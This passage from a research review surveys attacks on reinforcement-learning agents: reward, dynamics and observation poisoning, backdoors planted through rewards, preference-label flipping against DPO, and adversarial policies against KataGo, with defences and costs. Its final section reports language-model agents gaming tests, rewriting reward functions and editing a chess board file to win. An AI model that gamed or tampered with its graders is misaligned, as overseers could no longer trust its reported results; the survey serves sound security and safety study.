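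A cleverer attacker apparently could not do much better against UCB. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves the first lower bound on how much an attacker must change to subvert that algorithm. Its own attack comes within a factor of about log log *T* of that bound, and this factor is less than 3 for 10 million rounds. The paper also suggests that UCB may be the easiest bandit algorithm to exploit, compared with randomised ones such as ε-greedy.

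### When rewards have a limited range

In most tasks, an action also changes the state, which affects the rewards the agent can earn later. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that play *T* episodes of a fixed length. The best algorithms for this setting have regret that grows roughly with √*T*, and the total change an attacker needs grows at the same rate.

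That result assumes that a reward can be any number. If every reward must lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes only rewards can't force every target policy. The paper proves this with an environment that has two states and lasts two steps:

- In state 1, staying pays 0.25. Moving pays 1 and leads to state 2.
- In state 2, staying pays 0.6. Moving pays 1 and leads back to state 1.

The attacker wants the agent to always stay. From state 1, staying twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker can cut the reward for moving only to 0, the lowest value allowed, and an agent that moves and then stays still earns 0 + 0.6 = 0.6. With no lower limit, the attacker could set the reward for moving to −1 and get the target policy.

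The attacker could also lower the 0.6, but the proof excludes this option. Staying in state 2 is part of the target policy, and an attacker who changes the rewards for target actions has to keep changing them after the agent has adopted that policy, like the attacker who raises article B's rewards. "Infeasible" here therefore means infeasible without changing rewards indefinitely.

Replacing the agent's actions before they reach the environment doesn't work by itself in this example either, since it can only produce a tie. Changing rewards and replacing actions together works for any target policy, with total interference of order √*T*. The paper also shows that no attack can beat this rate against every learner, because an existing robust algorithm withstands smaller totals. A simple range check on rewards completely protects some tasks against an attacker who controls only the rewards and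 wants to stop interfering at some point.

### Prices for changing rewards and dynamics

Altering an environment's transition dynamics is the nearest thing in this literature to altering the physical world. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, considered attackers who change only rewards or only dynamics. The extended version by Rakhsha and Radanovic allows both at once and gives each a price. For an action *a* in state *s*, the cost is

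*C*ᵣ × (change in reward) + *C*ₚ × (sum of the changes in next-state probabilities).

The researchers then combine these costs across the environment. For an agent that plans with a complete, already altered model it has been given, they use the largest cost for any single pair of state and action. For an agent that learns step by step, they add up the costs over time.

Suppose the attacker wants to make an action look worse by an amount *x*. Lowering its reward by *x* costs *C*ᵣ · *x*. The attacker can also make the action lead to a bad state more often. Moving probability *q* from a good next state to the worst one lowers the action's value by γ · *q* · *gap*, where *gap* is the difference in value between those two states under the target policy. This costs 2 · *C*ₚ · *q*, because one probability falls by *q* and another rises by *q*. Changing the dynamics is therefore the cheaper route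 when

γ · *C*ᵣ · *gap* > 2 · *C*ₚ.

Rakhsha and Radanovic set γ = 0.99, *C*ᵣ = 3 and *C*ₚ = 1 in their simulations, which makes the break-even gap 2 / (0.99 × 3), or about 0.67. If *C*ᵣ and *C*ₚ are equal, the gap is 2 / 0.99, or about 2.02. The table compares the two cases for a state gap of 1 and an attacker who wants to make an action look worse by 0.1.

| Prices | Break-even gap | Cost through rewards | Cost through dynamics |
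|---|---|---|---|
| *C*ᵣ = 3, *C*ₚ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| *C*ᵣ = 1, *C*ₚ = 1 | 2.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

For the same environment and attacker's aim, the paper's weights favour attacking through the dynamics, but if changes to rewards and dynamics are weighted equally, attacking through rewards takes half as much change. The researchers chose the weights for their simulations, so the result can't settle which attack is easier in practice. The formula is more useful for showing where changes to the dynamics are effective. They have more effect where mistakes have lasting consequences, because the possible next states then differ more in value. For example, a slightly higher chance of slipping does more damage beside a staircase than in the middle of a car park.

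An attacker who changes only the dynamics can't make an action any less attractive once that action leads to the worst state with near certainty. Changes to rewards have no such limit in this model, and Rakhsha and colleagues prove that a large enough change can always make the target policy optimal.

The simulations show the same difference. In one environment, the agent could move left or right along a chain of four states, and the attacker wanted it always to go right. The researchers varied the margin, the amount by which the target policy's average reward had to exceed that of any other policy. Changing rewards alone worked at every margin tested, from 0 to 1, though larger margins required larger changes. Changing dynamics alone became infeasible above a margin of 0.75. Changing both could require much less change overall than changing either alone, because the attacker can use the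 dynamics where the gaps are wide and the rewards for the rest. A navigation task with nine states gave the same pattern.

The smallest change that deceives a planner can be a bad choice against a learner. The smallest joint attack on the planner also altered rewards and transitions for the target actions. When the researchers used it on an agent that was still learning, the total change grew in proportion to time, because the agent kept taking the altered actions. An attack that left the target actions alone required a larger change against the planner but far less total change against the learner.

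The attacks also differ in how long they take to compute. On a chain of 100 states, computing a change to the rewards took 0.6 seconds, compared with 127 seconds for the dynamics and 273 for both. Finding the best change to rewards is a convex problem, so any solution that no small adjustment can improve is the best overall. Problems that involve the dynamics are generally not convex, and the researchers could find only approximate solutions. These times are short, but they grow with the number of states, and a real robot has far more than 100.

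For larger environments, one would have to rely on the paper's general bounds, which are loose. With the paper's settings, a spread of 1 between the best and worst states, and a negligible margin, any successful attack must cost at least about 0.006 times the target policy's initial disadvantage, while the guaranteed upper bound can be as high as 3 times that disadvantage. The true cost could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of roughly 500.

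### Environments that resist cheap attacks

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* studies an attacker who can change the reward by at most Δ at each step. With discount factor γ, this can shift the discounted total the agent expects from an action by at most Δ / (1 − γ). The attacker can raise the total for the target action and lower the total for the best action by up to that amount each, so the attack must fail if the best action originally led by more than 2Δ / (1 − γ). The paper also proves that the attacker can succeed if Δ exceeds (1 + γ) / 2 times the original lead.

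The paper's example is a short corridor with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. Limiting the attacker's changes to less than 0.0069 per step protects the agent, while a limit above 0.132 lets the attacker succeed. The theorems don't establish what happens between these thresholds. The upper threshold is (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) times the lower one, so the gap widens as the agent gives more weight to future rewards, from a factor of 19 at γ = 0.9 to 199 at γ = 0.99. The much faster attack that adapts to the learner's internal state can need larger changes, and in this example a limit of 1 is enough for it.

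The paper suggests designing rewards so that the best action has a much higher value than the others. This helps if the attacker can't change rewards by more than a fixed amount. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the change an attacker needs ten times larger, but it won't hinder someone who can write any number into the reward channel.

In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) ask whether the total cost can be sublinear, meaning that the average cost per episode falls towards zero as learning goes on. They study linear MDPs, in which numerical features describe each pair of state and action. The reward and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of those features.

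The test looks for a false set of reward weights, of ordinary size, that gives the target action the highest long-term value in every state the target policy visits, while leaving the reward for every target action unchanged. The attacker therefore changes nothing once the agent complies. If such weights can make the target actions better than the alternatives by some positive margin, the attacker can force the target policy at sublinear cost on any learner with sublinear regret. If they can't, the paper calls the environment intrinsically robust for that target policy, and the cost grows in proportion to time even against a standard learner with no special defences.

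A minimal case of robustness is an agent that chooses once between two actions that share a single feature. The target action has a feature value of 0.5 and its rival has a value of 1. The true weight is 0.8, so their rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. To keep the target action's reward at 0.4, the attacker has to leave the weight at 0.8, so the rival's reward stays at 0.8 and the rival still looks better. If the rival also had a feature of its own, the attacker could make only the rival look worse by changing the weight on that feature.

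This protection depends on the learner as well as the environment, because the learner must know that the two actions share a feature and draw conclusions about one from the other. If it treats them as unrelated arms, it faces the bandit problem again, and the attacker can push the rival's reward below 0.4 with a total change that grows only logarithmically over time. An environment counts as "intrinsically robust" if at least one learner with sublinear regret can resist attacks that make only small total changes, so the label does not mean that every learner is protected. The proof uses one particular algorithm, LSVI-UCB.

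The test also covers the earlier results. In the example by Rangi and colleagues, the best margin is −0.1, because the target policy earns 0.5 and its rival still earns 0.6. If the attacker instead has a limit Δ on each change, the best margin is 2(Δ − Δ₃) / (1 + γ), where Δ₃ is the upper of the two thresholds (0.132 in the corridor). The margin is therefore positive exactly when Δ exceeds Δ₃.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues then tried the test on three standard simulated control tasks, none of which is linear. They trained a neural network to describe each task with linear features, applied the test, and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes. The attacker wanted a two-legged runner to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stop at a right angle instead of balancing upright. They collected 100 learned descriptions that the test classed as attackable and 100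 that it classed as robust.

| Task | Classed as attackable: attacker reached its goal | Classed as robust: attacker failed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (the runner) | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted the results well, but most of its errors were wrong "robust" verdicts, which would hurt a defender. In Mountain Car, the attacker won in 12% of the cases classified as robust. The same task could also fall into either class depending on which features the network learned, and the researchers say their guarantee may not hold for the original, non-linear task. An engineer could use the test to compare candidate descriptions of a task, but shouldn't treat a "robust" verdict as a property of the task itself.

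An attacker who doesn't know the environment must change more. The paper gives a method for such an attacker in which, under several technical conditions, the amount of change grows with *T* to the power ¾. This table compares the growth rates without constants, so only the change from one column to the next is meaningful.

| Setting | Growth | *T* = 10,000 | *T* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits (Jun and colleagues) | log *T* | 9 | 14 |
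| Episodes with states, unlimited rewards (Rangi and colleagues) | √*T* | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attackable linear MDPs, unknown environment (Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues) | *T*^¾ | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| Robust linear MDPs (Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues) | *T* | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

### One model for attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards

These results concern agents that are still learning, and most involve changes to the agents' rewards. McMahan and colleagues instead study an agent with a fixed policy. At each step, the attacker may replace the state, the observation, the action and the reward, in that order. The attacker chooses each replacement from a permitted set, knowing what has already happened in that step.

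The attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) in which the victim is part of the environment, so the attacker can plan with any standard method. A channel is closed when the attacker may replace its value only with the true value. The same calculation can therefore find the worst attack through any channel or combination of channels.

The paper illustrates this on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has 20 steps to reach the goal in the bottom right. It earns 1 point for entering the goal and another for each step it stays there, and loses 20 points whenever it enters a square of lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible total is 3. The attacker can interfere freely, but only in two unmonitored regions at the top right and bottom left.

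| Channel under attack | Agent's total | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | The agent reaches the goal and stays there |
| State | 0 | The attacker keeps moving the agent, which never reaches the goal |
| Observation | −100 | The agent misjudges where it is and walks into lava |
| Action | −160 | The attacker's substituted moves take the agent into lava |

At 20 points per entry, −100 means five entries into lava and −160 means eight. Attacks on the state can put the agent directly onto lava, but the agent then sees correctly where it is and walks straight out. The total of exactly 0 suggests that the scoring also played a part, by penalizing the agent for its own moves into lava but not for being put there by the attacker. A penalty for every step spent on lava could have made state attacks look much worse.

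Truthful observations limit the damage because the policy can respond to its actual situation. Under an observation attack, the agent keeps making moves that would be right where it appears to be. The order of the three totals is specific to this grid, however. The totals measure only damage, because the example treats every permitted manipulation as effortless. Moving a real robot to another street takes physical work, while changing its recorded position may take one line of code.

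The agent in this example can defend itself perfectly if it knows which regions are unmonitored. It can then take an equally short route between them and still earn 3 points under the strongest attack. Most tasks won't offer an equally good route that avoids the attacker.

In general, the defender needs a policy that does well against the attacker's best response to it. An agent that always sees the true state can find one by working backwards from the last step. For each state, it works out how the attacker would respond to each action, picks the action that leaves it best off, and uses the resulting value in the calculation for the step before. McMahan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time when the task has a fixed length, even if the attacker can alter states, actions and rewards.

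This method fails when observations are altered, because the agent can no longer tell which state it is in. A reading of "clear road" could mean that the road is clear or that the attacker has hidden an obstacle, and the right response may depend on everything the agent saw earlier. Even against a single fixed attack, finding the best policy is as hard as solving a partially observable problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think none exists. The result also applies to nearly optimal defences and to policies that consider only the current observation.

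The attacker sees the true state and can still plan in polynomial time, so altering observations gives the attacker a computational advantage that altering rewards or states does not. The hardness result applies to the worst case, so a particular task may still have a good defence that is easy to find. Even so, the remaining defence problem is much easier if the designer can guarantee truthful observations.

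### Knowledge, access and size

Many of these theorems assume that the attacker knows a lot. The attacker that Rakhsha and Radanovic describe knows every reward and transition probability, though not the victim's learning algorithm. The one in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks* also sees the values the learner currently assigns to its actions. Later work has shown that attackers can often do without such knowledge. The attacker studied by Rangi and his colleagues learns about the environment during the attack and must change about √log *T* times as much, which is roughly 4 times for a million episodes. The attackers in these studies still need to see the agent's states, actions and rewards as they occur.

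The assumption that access to the channel is free is harder to justify. Suppose, hypothetically, that breaking into a company's server costs $10,000 and each unit of change to a reward then costs $1. The attacker who promotes article B needs about 5 units over a million rounds, so the attack costs about $10,005. Halving the total change would be a good theoretical result but would save less than $3. When the total change grows only with the logarithm of time, almost all of the expense comes from gaining access, which is missing from all of these theorems.

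The size of a change is also a poor measure of effort when one act has a lasting effect. The theorems count the change to each reward separately, which suits an attacker who intercepts messages one at a time. An attacker who can edit the reward program needs only one edit to alter every later reward. For that attacker, raising B's rewards takes no more effort than lowering A's, although the first change is 20,000 times as large by the theorem's measure. Changes to the dynamics can last in the same way. Oil spilled once on a warehouse floor changes thousands of later steps.

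An attack with a small total change can still be noticed if the change is concentrated in a few rounds. An operator watching the rewards would be far more likely to spot one change of 5 than ten changes of 0.5. In the attacks on UCB by Jun and colleagues, much of the change came near the beginning, when large reductions made the better arm look so bad that the learner avoided it for many rounds.

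The cost assigned to changes in dynamics is probably the least realistic part of these models. *C*ₚ is the same for every unit of probability moved, whatever the destination, and the attacker can send the agent to the worst state anywhere in the environment. This is reasonable in the simulated chain, because every action already had a small chance of sending the agent to a random state. But an attacker who can make a real delivery robot skid half a metre can't move it into a river two streets away. Physical changes mostly lead to nearby states, which often differ little in value, so fewer such changes would meet the break-even condition than the formula suggests.

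## Simulation experiments on trained agents

The theorems above cover small environments or learners simple enough to analyse. Most modern agents use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network picks the actions, and the theorems give little idea of how much an attacker must change to mislead such an agent. Researchers have instead trained these agents in simulators, attacked them and measured how far their scores fell.

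### Changing what the agent observes

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with three standard algorithms, froze the policies and then altered the images the agents received. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), cut the agent's score by half or more.

An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.001 disappears when a computer stores the image. The attacker therefore has to edit the numbers inside the agent's software. Concentrating the same total change in a few pixels did even more damage. In Pong, the altered pixels formed a fake ball below the real one.

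Attackers without access to the agent's network could still lower its score in most games by using changes designed for a different network they had trained on the same game. These changes were less effective than ones designed for the agent's own network, especially when the attackers didn't know which algorithm had trained the agent.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem as a state-adversarial MDP. This model adds a set B(*s*) to an ordinary MDP for each state *s*, containing the states an attacker may show the agent in place of *s*. The attacker picks one of them, ν(*s*), and the agent acts according to π(*a* | ν(*s*)), but the next state still depends on the true state *s*. In a POMDP, by contrast, observations follow fixed probabilities, and no attacker picks the most harmful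 one.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never acts at random. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example where this is no longer true, because an attacker makes the agent mistake one state for another. The policy that would normally be best earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random still earns some because its actions don't depend on what it sees. In some cases no policy is best in every state.

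They also prove a limit on the damage. Let *D* be the largest difference that a permitted false observation can make to the agent's action probabilities, from 0 (none) to 1 (no overlap). Then the agent loses at most

2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · *R* · *D*,

where *R* is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. With γ = 0.99, this comes to about 19,800 · *R* · *D*. But no agent can lose more than 200 · *R* in total, so the limit is informative only if *D* is below about 1%. It is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues penalised agents whose actions changed when their observations changed slightly.

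In the Atari experiments, the attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the attack cut a standard agent's score from 21 to −21, while an agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. In Freeway, the standard agent's score fell from 34 to 0 and the penalised agent's from 33.9 to 23.7.

Attacking an agent while it learns is the obvious defence, but it often failed. On a simulated two-legged walker, a standard agent scored about 4,600, but one attacked in half its training steps scored −11 even when nobody attacked it afterwards. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a weak attack does little to make the agent robust, while a strong one can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, because errors compound from step to step.

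*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best recent results for robust training. The experiments used four simulated robots whose observations are normalised readings such as joint positions and speeds. The table compares SAC, a standard training algorithm, with the better of the paper's two new methods. "Worst attack" is the lowest average score under any attack the researchers tried.

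| Robot | Largest change per reading | Standard, no attack | Standard, random noise | Standard, worst attack | Robust, no attack | Robust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 | 6,027 | 4,647 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,199 | 3,213 | 2,979 | 3,297 | 3,212 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 5,866 | 5,601 | 337 | 5,604 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 6,583 | 996 | −1,953 | 6,719 | 2,757 |

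The standard Walker2d agent lost 94% of its score, while the standard Hopper agent lost very little, even though the permitted change was larger for Hopper. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to damage, even within one channel, simulator and learning algorithm.

Robust training barely lowered the agent's normal score in Walker2d, but in HalfCheetah the robust agent's normal score was 45% lower than the standard agent's. For an operator who cares only about average score, the robust HalfCheetah agent is better only if attacks affect more than about 51% of episodes. The break-even point for Walker2d is about 5%. An operator who mainly fears one serious crash would choose robust training even if attacks were much rarer.

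Some loss of performance may be unavoidable when an agent is made robust to false observations. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of two bridges across a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. An agent that sees its position accurately should take the short bridge, but an agent that may be seeing false positions should take the wider one, even though this makes every trip longer.

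All these robust scores depend on which attacks the researchers tried. In Walker2d, an agent trained by an older robust method scored 4,323 without interference and at least 3,967 under six of the eight attacks tested. The other two, from attackers that had learned by trial and error to mislead this particular agent, cut its score below 300. Two similar attackers, trained with a different algorithm, found almost no weakness. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) also cites work by Korkmaz that found leading robust agents for Atari games remained vulnerable to other kinds of change.

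### Changing the rewards or preferences an agent learns from

In experiments on the reward channel, the attack takes place during training. Some attacks, such as those by Xu, Zeng and Singh, leave the agent with a poor policy, which an operator would probably notice before deploying the agent.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the agent does its job normally until a trigger, such as a particular pattern, appears in its observations. The agent then takes an action the attacker chose. *SleeperNets* (2024) tested backdoors planted through false rewards in simulated robot navigation, video games, driving and stock trading. Under a fixed limit on how much training data could be poisoned, its attack triggered the chosen action more reliably than two earlier methods and more consistently preserved the agent's normal performance. To use a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data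 and, later, to something the agent observes.

The paper measures success as the probability that the agent takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears in observations from an otherwise normal run. This probability doesn't measure how much harm the action would do. One wrong turn might only delay a navigation robot by a few seconds but do far more harm in a car.

HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, is one of the few tasks on which researchers have attacked both rewards and observations. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues changed rewards during training to teach the robot to run backwards. Nakanishi and colleagues changed 17 observation readings by up to 0.15 at every step to make a trained robot score badly. The two attacks have different aims and are measured in different units, so the results can't establish whether rewards or observations are easier to attack.

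Language models have a related weakness because developers often tune them on pairs of responses, each labelled with the one a person preferred. An attacker can change what the model learns by flipping these labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies this attack on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on such pairs without first building a separate reward function.

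During training, each comparison pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, flipping one label changes this push by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The size of the change is at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. If the unaltered data would push a model away from the attacker's target policy with total strength *G*, the flips have to cancel that push, so the attacker needs at least *G* / (2β) of them.

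For example, if β is 0.1 and *G* is 80, the attacker must flip at least 400 labels, or 4% of a dataset of 10,000. With a million comparisons of the same kind, *G* would be about a hundred times larger and the minimum would be about 40,000 labels, again 4%. The attacker must therefore change more labels in a bigger dataset, but about the same share of them. Earlier work cited in the paper found that attackers who add false comparisons, instead of flipping existing labels, also need a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

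In preference poisoning, the share of labels an attacker must flip depends on the target, and the formula gives only a minimum. Flips push in different directions, and sometimes no combination of them produces the target. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-hard in general. In tests on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the success of the paper's attacks depended strongly on how the directions of the available flips related to one another.

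The simplified models score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. In a full neural network, the effect of flipping a label changes as the model learns, so a developer shouldn't treat the formula as a safety margin for a real chatbot. An attacker may gain access more easily here than in the other experiments, because someone paid to label responses can give false answers. However, if an attack requires flipping at least 4% of the labels, one person who supplies 1% can't carry it out alone.

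### Opponents that change only their own behaviour

An attacker who shares the agent's surroundings can mislead it just by acting strangely. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this in games between simulated robots. The attacker controlled one player and learned by playing repeatedly against the other, whose software and observations it could not alter.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the attacker's blocker won 86%. The attacker's blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over or failed to get past.

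The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical reading. The runner beat the strange blocker in 99% of games, although its results against a normal blocker got worse. The attack therefore worked mainly through what the runner saw, not by physically obstructing it. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the attack's success, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

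The researchers trained five attackers against each victim and reported the best. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million steps its victim had taken. Together, the five took 100 million steps, or 7–15% of the victim's training, not counting a search through 100 training settings. The method didn't beat every victim. In a sumo game, where the attacker lost if it fell, two of the three attackers did worse than normal opponents.

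Those victims were not especially capable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used a similar approach against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and it plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

The researchers measured training compute in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computation on one V100 graphics chip. Their first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. A simple rule against such passes stopped this attack completely and barely affected KataGo's strength.

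The researchers then trained a new attacker against the version of KataGo with the rule. It lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, and won more than 97% of games when KataGo used a superhuman level of search. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, so one easily added rule had raised the compute needed for a successful attack roughly a hundredfold.

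Both attackers were poor at Go and lost to amateurs. But skilled players learned the ring strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Most of the 2,200 GPU-days therefore went into discovering the weakness. Once somebody had published it, others could exploit it with some practice.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, training it against new attackers over nine rounds, and replacing its network with a different type, a vision transformer. They trained new attackers against each version. The cost of each attacker in the table includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

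| Version attacked | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, GPU-days | Share of victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| Trained on examples, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 9% |
| Same version | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 | 467% |

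The shares in the last column can be misleading because they depend on how much computation went into training the victim. The attack on the May 2024 version of KataGo took 65% more computation than the attack on the original and won less often, but it was a smaller share of the victim's training computation because that version had trained for much longer. The vision transformer looks hard to beat by this measure only because its own training was short, at 563 GPU-days.

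The totals also overstate the cost for someone who already has an earlier attacker. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version started from one that had already been trained for 3,378 GPU-days, and it needed only 293 more, or 0.7% of KataGo's training. At a hypothetical rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, someone with the earlier attacker would pay about $7,000, compared with about $88,000 from scratch.

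Nine rounds of training did help. Another new attacker won 81% of games when this version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Examining more positions protected this version well against that attacker, but much less against the one in the table.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes relatively little computation. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to withstand them. But a defender who has to anticipate every variation is in a much worse position, since most of the successful new attacks used the same basic ring trick with small changes that a human player would hardly notice. Similarly, in Gleave and colleagues' earlier work with robots, further training protected a victim against one strange opponent, but the same attack method then found another, which relied more on physically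 getting in the way.

### What the simulations leave out

Adversarial policies need the least access during the attack, since the attacker only has to be in the same place as the agent. Preparing the attack takes more access. Gleave and colleagues assumed unlimited practice against the victim, and the Go researchers could run KataGo's network, which is free to download, on any position they liked. An attacker couldn't download a company's delivery robot in the same way. Practicing against the real robot for 20 million steps, at ten steps per second, would take 23 days without a break, and its owner would be able to see it happening.

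Real sensors are also noisier than simulated ones. Noise can hinder an attacker, because a lens and compression software may destroy a carefully chosen change. It can also do serious damage without an attacker. Random noise alone cut the standard Ant agent's score by 85%, so a real robot that behaved this way would fail with ordinary sensor errors of the same size. In Walker2d, random noise cut the standard agent's score by 5% and the worst attack cut it by 94%. Most of that damage came from the careful choice of change, so anything that blurred the change could greatly weaken the attack.

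Few of these experiments include anyone trying to detect the attack. Most researchers instead limit the size of each change and hope that small changes go unnoticed. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) argues that small changes can still be detected, because a monitor can check whether successive readings are consistent. For example, if a parked robot's reported position jumps back and forth by ten centimetres, something is clearly wrong, but a slow drift of the same distance might go unnoticed.

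They studied altered actions and measured *I*, the average amount of evidence of an attack that each step gives a monitor. If the monitor may raise a false alarm only once in *T* steps, the shortest possible average delay before it detects an attack is roughly ln(*T*) / *I* steps. With one false alarm allowed per million steps, an attack with *I* = 1 could go undetected for about 14 steps, and one with *I* = 0.01 for about 1,400. Either delay may be long enough for an attacker who needs only a few seconds. An attacker who has to deceive a frozen policy all day would need a much smaller *I*, and would probably have to do less damage at each step.

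## Tampering and gaming by language-model agents

Unlike the agents in most of these simulations, an agent built on a language model can often access the program that computes its reward. When it writes software, the folder it works in may include the files used to determine whether its work passes.

### Graders within reach

A typical coding task starts with a written description, some existing code and a set of tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right outputs. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. When it submits its work, a script runs the tests and converts the results into a score. Developers give the agent access to the tests so it can find its own mistakes, but an agent that can edit the code can often edit the tests too.

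Similarly, when an agent trains a machine-learning model, the script that measures the model's accuracy may be in the agent's own workspace. The agent can then raise its score either by improving the model or by changing the script (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026, *RewardHackingAgents*). Weak tests also matter during training, because developers often use them as the source of reward when training language models to write code (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*).

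Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and one test checks that the input 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. An agent that writes code to return 1, 2, 3 for exactly that input is gaming the test without changing it. An agent that edits the test so that any output passes is tampering with the reward function. An agent that leaves the scoring script alone but alters a results file the script reads is engaging in reward-input tampering.

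An agent can game a test that is merely weak, but to tamper it must be able to change the grader or what the grader reads. Locking the test files therefore stops an agent from editing them but not from writing code to fit them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark where agents can do both, and uses hidden tests, a check for edited test files and a language model as a judge to detect cheating. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Many other studies report a single rate of "cheating" or "reward hacking" that combines gaming with tampering.

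### Early evidence and its critics

In 2024, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on a sequence of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a new task in which they could rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models rewrote it without having been trained to, but in less than 1% of trials. It also reports that neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

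The training tasks involved gaming and the final one involved tampering, so the experiment suggests that learning to game can lead to tampering. Later work points the same way. Cheating learned on some training tasks can spread to unrelated ones, according to *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Part of the evidence it cites is *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). A developer who tolerates gaming during training may therefore face tampering later.

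Prompted models tampered far more often than the models in the 2024 experiment. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test in which Palisade Research, an AI-safety group, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Editing the board resembles reward-input tampering, because the rules for deciding the winner stay the same but are applied to a false position.

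Uuk and colleagues reviewed both experiments in a wider assessment of the evidence that people could lose control of AI. They graded 19 studies on whether each measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole of it, and applied outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". Their main doubt about the 2024 experiment was that its curriculum might never arise naturally. They also questioned the small number of prompt variants in the chess experiment and thought the behaviour was loosely defined. Neither experiment established how readily models would cheat without a special curriculum or a particular prompt.

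"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean tampering is unlikely. It is a fair grade for those two studies, but Uuk and colleagues stopped adding studies in August 2025 and covered models released up to mid-2025. Since then, several groups have measured cheating by ordinary released models, often on tasks whose instructions forbade it.

### How often current models cheat

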